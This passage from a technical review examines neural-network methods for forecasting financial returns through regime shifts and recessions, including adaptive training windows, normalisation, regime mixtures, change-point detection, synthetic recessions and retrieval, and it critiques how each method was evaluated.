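Berger then compared the networks with ARMA models on S&P 500 returns from 2018 to 2022, retraining once a year. The plain network's squared error was lower than the ARMA model's by 0.4% in 2018, 1% in 2019, 12% in 2020 and 21% in 2022. To qualify, a network had to beat the ARMA model on both the training data and the test data, so Berger chose the winners partly by their test results. No network qualified in 2021. The ARMA model was also a weak benchmark in 2022, because its error of 1.59% was larger than the standard deviation of returns that year, 1.51%.

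The study doesn't show that networks detect anything beyond linear patterns and volatility. The simulated returns contained nothing else, and Berger checked the forecast errors on the real returns only for linear correlation, which can miss non-linear patterns. The networks predicted only a single return for each day, so they couldn't forecast volatility, which Berger leaves to later research.

For a stronger test, a researcher could fit an ARMA–GARCH model to real returns, simulate many histories from it, and train the same network separately on the real history and each simulated one. If the network beat the linear model by more on the real returns than on nearly all the simulated ones, it would probably have found structure that the ARMA–GARCH model misses. That structure could still be a simple rule, so the researcher would also need to compare the network's forecasts with known patterns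 such as momentum and reversal.

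## Methods meant to help networks through a regime shift

During a regime shift, a network may have outdated training data, inputs outside its training range or too few past crises to learn from. Researchers have proposed remedies for each of these problems, as well as methods that leave the forecasts unchanged but flag when users should not rely on them.

### Retraining and the length of the training window

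The simplest remedy for outdated training data is to retrain the network often, but new data enter a long window slowly. Suppose a network is retrained every day on the latest 750 trading days, the length that Fischer and Krauss used. A month into a crisis, only 20 of those days, or 2.7%, come from the crisis. A 250-day window raises the share to 8% but leaves a third as much data for estimating the weights.

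*The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* derives an upper limit on the forecast error that describes this choice. The limit has three parts: the error from a model too simple for the true relation, the estimation error, which shrinks as the window grows, and the change in the market within the window, which grows with it. In one example, the true relation drifts at a rate of η per day. For a window of k days, the last two parts are roughly

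linear model: 1/k + kη

flexible model: 1/k^(2/3) + kη

If η is 0.0001 and the omitted constants equal one, the best window is 100 days for the linear model and about 197 for the flexible one. The two parts add up to 0.020 for the linear model and 0.049 for the flexible one, so the flexible model has the lower limit only if the linear model's simplicity adds more than 0.029 to its limit. If the market changes four times as fast, that threshold rises to about 0.046, so rapid change favours simple models trained on short windows.

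The same paper tests ATOMS, its method for choosing the model and window together, on 17 US industry portfolios from January 1990 to November 2016. ATOMS compares candidate models in pairs and adjusts how much past data it uses for each comparison. Its average out-of-sample R² was 4.9%, about 14% higher than the best fixed-window method's. In the 1990–91 recession its R² was 2.7%, compared with 0.9% for the best fixed window. The gap was much smaller in 2001 (12.5% against 11.7%) and in 2007–09 (4.1% against 3.9%), when the closest competing methods used long windows.

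The benchmark for these figures is a forecast of zero, which is easier to beat than a forecast of the average return when shares tend to rise. For a portfolio with an average monthly return of 0.6% and a standard deviation of 5%, always forecasting the average would give an R² of about 1.4%.

The paper also reports that in all three recessions, a linear model trained on the latest 64 months beat a random forest trained on the whole history in more than half of the industries. But the data begin in September 1987, so the 64-month window covered the whole history until early 1993. Both models therefore had the same months to learn from in the 1990–91 recession, so the linear model won there because it was simpler. Neither model is recurrent, but the same trade-off applies to a network that needs a long history.

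### Normalising each window by itself

When prices or returns move outside the training range, a researcher can subtract each input window's mean, divide by its standard deviation, and reverse both steps on the forecast. Kim and colleagues published a popular version, reversible instance normalisation, in 2022. The example below applies the method to two invented weeks of daily returns, in percent.

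| Week | Returns | Mean | Standard deviation | After normalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.5, −0.5, 0, −0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.45 | 1.12, −1.12, 0, −1.12, 1.12 |
| Crisis | 2, −6, −2, −6, 2 | −2 | 3.58 | 1.12, −1.12, 0, −1.12, 1.12 |

The market lost about 10% in the crisis week, but the network receives the same five numbers in both cases. This keeps its inputs within the range of its training data, but the network can no longer learn that markets behave differently after a volatile week.

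Reversing the normalisation also builds a rule into the forecast. If the network's normalised output is zero, the final forecast is the window's mean. When the inputs are returns, this is a momentum rule, which forecasts 0% a day after the calm week and −2% a day after the crisis week. When the inputs are price levels, the forecast is the window's average price, which implies a rebound after a crash. As with the random-feature model that Nagel examined, a researcher could mistake a rule imposed by the design for something learned from the data.

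Supplying the mean and standard deviation as separate inputs restores the lost information. Dividing returns by recent volatility without subtracting the mean is a milder alternative that preserves at least their direction.

### Mixtures of regimes

A single model's fit is a compromise between calm markets and crises. A mixture model instead has a component for each regime and a gate that sets each component's weight. Suppose the gate gives 80% weight to a calm component with a daily standard deviation of 1% and 20% to a crisis component with 3%, both normal and centred on zero. The chance of a daily fall of more than 4% is then 1.8%, compared with 0.7% under a single normal distribution with the same mean and overall variance.

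*DeRegiME* (Wood, Zohren and Roberts, 2026) uses up to 16 regimes, which differ mainly in how widely outcomes vary and how common extreme ones are. The regimes share one network for the central forecast, so the system can widen its range of likely outcomes in a crisis, but it has no separate crisis model for the direction of prices.

They trained the system on daily closes of the Nasdaq index from 1990 to June 2014 and tested it from December 2017 to December 2024. Each forecast covers the next 24 trading days. The score in the table is the negative logarithm of the probability density the forecast assigned to the actual outcome, so lower is better. The comparison model uses a single heavy-tailed distribution. An encoder is the part of the network that processes past prices. None of the three encoders is recurrent.

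| Encoder | Regime mixture | Single distribution | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST (a transformer) | 0.895 | 0.954 | −0.059 |
| DLinear (a linear model) | 0.854 | 0.879 | −0.025 |
| TimeMixer | 0.952 | 0.906 | +0.046 |

The average difference is −0.013, so the mixture assigned about 1.3% more probability density to the actual outcomes. The paper's headline improvement of 20.3% is an average over ten data sets, including electricity use and weather. The improvement for the Nasdaq is 1.4%, with an uncertainty of 2.6 percentage points. Percentage changes in this score also depend on the units. Measuring prices in units a tenth as large would add 2.3 to every score and reduce the PatchTST improvement from 6.2% to 1.8%.

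The published comparisons include neither a persistence forecast nor scores for GARCH, the older model of clustered volatility, so it is unclear whether the mixture improves on either. The linear encoder had the lowest squared error on the Nasdaq, 0.371, when used with a simpler output that forecasts quantiles. Its error with the regime mixture was 0.386.

All the neural models in this test normalise each window, so the test doesn't show whether normalisation helped. It also has no separate score for the 2020 crash. A chart of the gate shows that its weights for next-day forecasts stayed fairly stable through the crash, while its weights for forecasts 24 days ahead shifted.

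### Change-point signals

A momentum strategy loses money when a trend reverses, because its signals still reflect the old trend. Wood, Roberts and Zohren (2021), in *Slow Momentum with Fast Reversion*, added a change-point detector to an LSTM that chooses daily positions in 50 futures markets. For each market, the detector fits two statistical models to recent returns, one with the same behaviour throughout and one that allows a single change. The LSTM receives the estimated time of the change and a score:

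score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−G))

G is the amount by which allowing a change improves the log-likelihood, a measure of fit. The score is 0.5 when G is 0 and approaches 1 as G grows. For S&P 500 futures in the first quarter of 2020, G was 40.1, so the score was practically 1. But a G of 5 gives 0.993, so the score barely distinguishes a moderate change from a crash.

The researchers retrained the LSTM every five years on all data since 1990 and tested it on data from 1995 to 2020. The table shows annual Sharpe ratios before trading costs.

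| Days of returns the detector uses | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| No detector | 1.62 |
| 10 | 1.77 |
| 21 | 2.04 |
| 63 | 2.08 |
| 126 | 1.75 |
| 252 | 1.45 |
| Chosen on validation data | 2.16 |

The best simple trend rule had a ratio of 0.94. Wood and colleagues repeated the experiment five times for 2015 to 2020 with a 21-day detector, which raised the ratio by 70% on average. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for most of these methods, because the LSTM was the same with and without the detector. Trading costs would reduce all the figures, since the strategy often reverses its positions.

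The detector may mainly measure volatility. Suppose daily volatility doubles from 1% to 2%. If the behaviour before and after the change were known exactly, G would grow by about 0.8 a day and reach 5 in just over six days. If volatility stayed at 1% and the average daily return fell from 0.05% to −0.10%, G would grow by only 0.011 a day and take about 444 days to reach 5, which is longer than the longest window in the test.

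The LSTM's main inputs are returns divided by recent volatility, so without the detector it has little direct information about volatility. The benchmarks do not include an LSTM with recent volatility as an extra input, which would be a useful comparison.

Explicit detection only reacts to changes, so *DeePM* (2026), a later trading system, is instead trained to be robust to difficult regimes.

### Synthetic recessions

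Researchers can generate artificial recessions if history has too few. In *Creating Disasters*, Dannels (2023) used a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces artificial data while a second network learns to tell them from real data. The generator included an LSTM and learned from 125-day stretches of one-year and ten-year US Treasury yields between 1962 and 2016, each labelled by whether it contained a recession.

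Dannels then trained a forecasting LSTM on real data, synthetic data or both, and tested it from January 2017 to January 2023. The table shows root mean squared errors in percentage points.

| Forecast | Real data | Synthetic data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year yield, next day | 0.077 | 0.046 | 0.072 |
| Ten-year yield, next day | 0.253 | 0.062 | 0.073 |
| One-year yield, 15 days ahead | 0.244 | 0.355 | 0.307 |
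| Ten-year yield, 15 days ahead | 0.425 | 0.543 | 0.269 |

Training on synthetic data alone gave the best next-day forecasts and the worst 15-day forecasts. The largest improvement is probably due to a badly trained baseline, because the real-data network's next-day error on the ten-year yield was almost as large as the combined network's error 15 days ahead. The results table has no persistence forecast to check this against.

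This experiment also doesn't test the value of extra recessions. Recessions appeared in about 17% of the synthetic stretches and 18% of the real ones. However, there were 100,000 synthetic training windows and 13,710 real ones. In a second experiment, Dannels trained models to predict recessions and reports that adding synthetic recessions can improve these models.

Artificial examples may make a network less likely to memorise its few real ones. But the 1962–2016 data contain only seven recessions, and a thousand variations on them add no information about how an eighth might differ. The generator is also unreliable. In several attempts it produced nearly all straight lines, so Dannels had to experiment to find a version that worked.

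### Retrieving similar episodes

Another approach looks up past days that resemble today. *History Rhymes* (Khanna, Berger and colleagues, 2025) describes each day by its news headlines and four economic measures: inflation, unemployment, output and the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. The system finds the five most similar earlier days and averages the numerical representations of their headlines. A logistic regression, rather than a recurrent network, combines this average with recent market data to forecast the direction of the next move. The system does not retrieve what the market did after those earlier days.

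They trained the system on the S&P 500 from 2007 to 2023 and tested it on two stocks in 2024. The table shows annual Sharpe ratios without trading costs.

| Inputs | Apple | Exxon Mobil |
|---|---|---|
| Market data | −1.58 | 1.39 |
| News | −2.30 | 0.31 |
| Market, news and economic data | −0.01 | 2.65 |
| Retrieval by news | −1.63 | 1.66 |
| Retrieval by news and economic data | 0.95 | 0.61 |

The abstract describes the last method as the only one with positive trading results, but all five have positive Sharpe ratios on Exxon, where that method ranks fourth. Some of the Exxon figures must be wrong, because the method with a Sharpe ratio of 2.65 also has a profit factor (total gains divided by total losses) of 0.89, which means it lost money. On Apple, the retrieval method predicted the direction correctly on only 45% of days, and its Sharpe ratio of 0.95 is within one standard error of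 zero for a one-year test.

The retrieved days hardly varied either. The example queries were from January, February and September 2024, and the three matches listed for each always included 19 July 2018 and 31 January 2020. The economic data changed the similarity scores by less than 0.001.

Asaad and colleagues' language-model system estimates the current regime from the average squared return over the last few days, so on the first day of a crash it would still select past examples suited to a calm market.

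### Detecting recessions

In the October 2023 version of their paper, which Quantpedia quotes, Wang and colleagues attach a decoder to a trained forecasting network to reconstruct the network's inputs from the output of an intermediate layer. Because training uses only non-recession data, the decoder should reconstruct ordinary days well and unfamiliar ones badly. Wang and colleagues propose using the average absolute reconstruction error as a recession index. They prefer this to an ordinary classifier because recession days are rare.

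They report that the error rises notably in recessions and stays fairly low otherwise, but large price moves alone could cause this. Suppose a decoder reconstructs returns between −2% and 2% perfectly and turns anything beyond that range into −2% or 2%. Its error is zero for a 1% fall and four percentage points for either a 6% fall or a 6% rise.

Three episodes would help show whether the decoder detects recessions or volatility. Volatility was ordinary in the recessions of 1980 and 1981–82, while shares crashed in October 1987 without a recession. A recession detector should react to the two recessions but not the crash, and a volatility detector should react only to the crash. In their first version, Wang and colleagues found that the GRU's yearly errors closely followed volatility, so the decoder's errors may do so as well. The decoder would also need to beat a simple index such as the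 volatility of the last 20 days.

Even a volatility detector could give a useful warning. One that reacted within ten trading days of the market's peak on 19 February 2020 would have raised an alarm by 4 March, before most of the fall and three months before NBER announced the recession. But in the recession that began in December 2007, trading was most volatile in the autumn of 2008, so an alarm triggered by that volatility would have come about nine months after the recession began.

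False alarms are also a problem because recessions make up only about 14% of the months since 1945. If a detector raises an alarm on 80% of recession days and 20% of expansion days, only 39% of its alarms will come in recessions.

### Abstaining when confidence is low

Another method is to withhold forecasts that are likely to be wrong. In the related undergraduate thesis, Wang and colleagues designed a similar network that produces a confidence score with each forecast. They found that forecasting only when the score was above a "carefully selected confidence threshold" could lower errors in recessions.

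But the errors may fall only because the network skips the most volatile days. Suppose a recession has 80 days with a volatility of 1% and 20 days with 4%, and a network always forecasts a return of zero. Its mean squared error is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 16 = 4.0. If it abstains on the 20 volatile days, the error falls to 1.0, although its skill is zero in both cases. A fair test would set the threshold before the test recession, measure skill on the remaining days, and compare the confidence score with a rule that abstains whenever volatility is high.

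Abstaining on volatile days can also reduce profits, because the network's most profitable forecasts may come on those days. The result depends on whether the investor holds shares or cash while the network abstains.

### Crises the designers had already seen

The table compares the tests of the forecasting methods.

| Method | Test period | US recessions in the test | Main comparison | First published |
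|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive window (ATOMS) | 1990–2016 | 3 | Fixed windows | 2025 |
| Regime mixture (DeRegiME) | 2017–24 | 1 | Same encoders with simpler outputs | 2026 |
| Change-point LSTM | 1995–2020 | At least 2 | Same LSTM without the detector | 2021 |
| Synthetic yields | 2017–23 | 1 | Same LSTM trained on real data | 2023 |
| Retrieval | 2024 | 0 | Four simpler versions | 2025 |

The researchers already knew about the crises in their test periods, although the networks had not trained on them. The abstract of the change-point paper gives the 2020 crash as an example of the problem that the method should solve. Wang and colleagues proposed their decoder after studying forecast errors in the same seven recessions. Hindsight may have influenced the designs, though this doesn't mean that anyone tuned a method on its test data.

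The data since the change-point LSTM was published include the bear market of 2022 but no recession. The code for ATOMS, DeRegiME and the retrieval system is public, so anyone could save the current versions and run them unchanged through the next recession.
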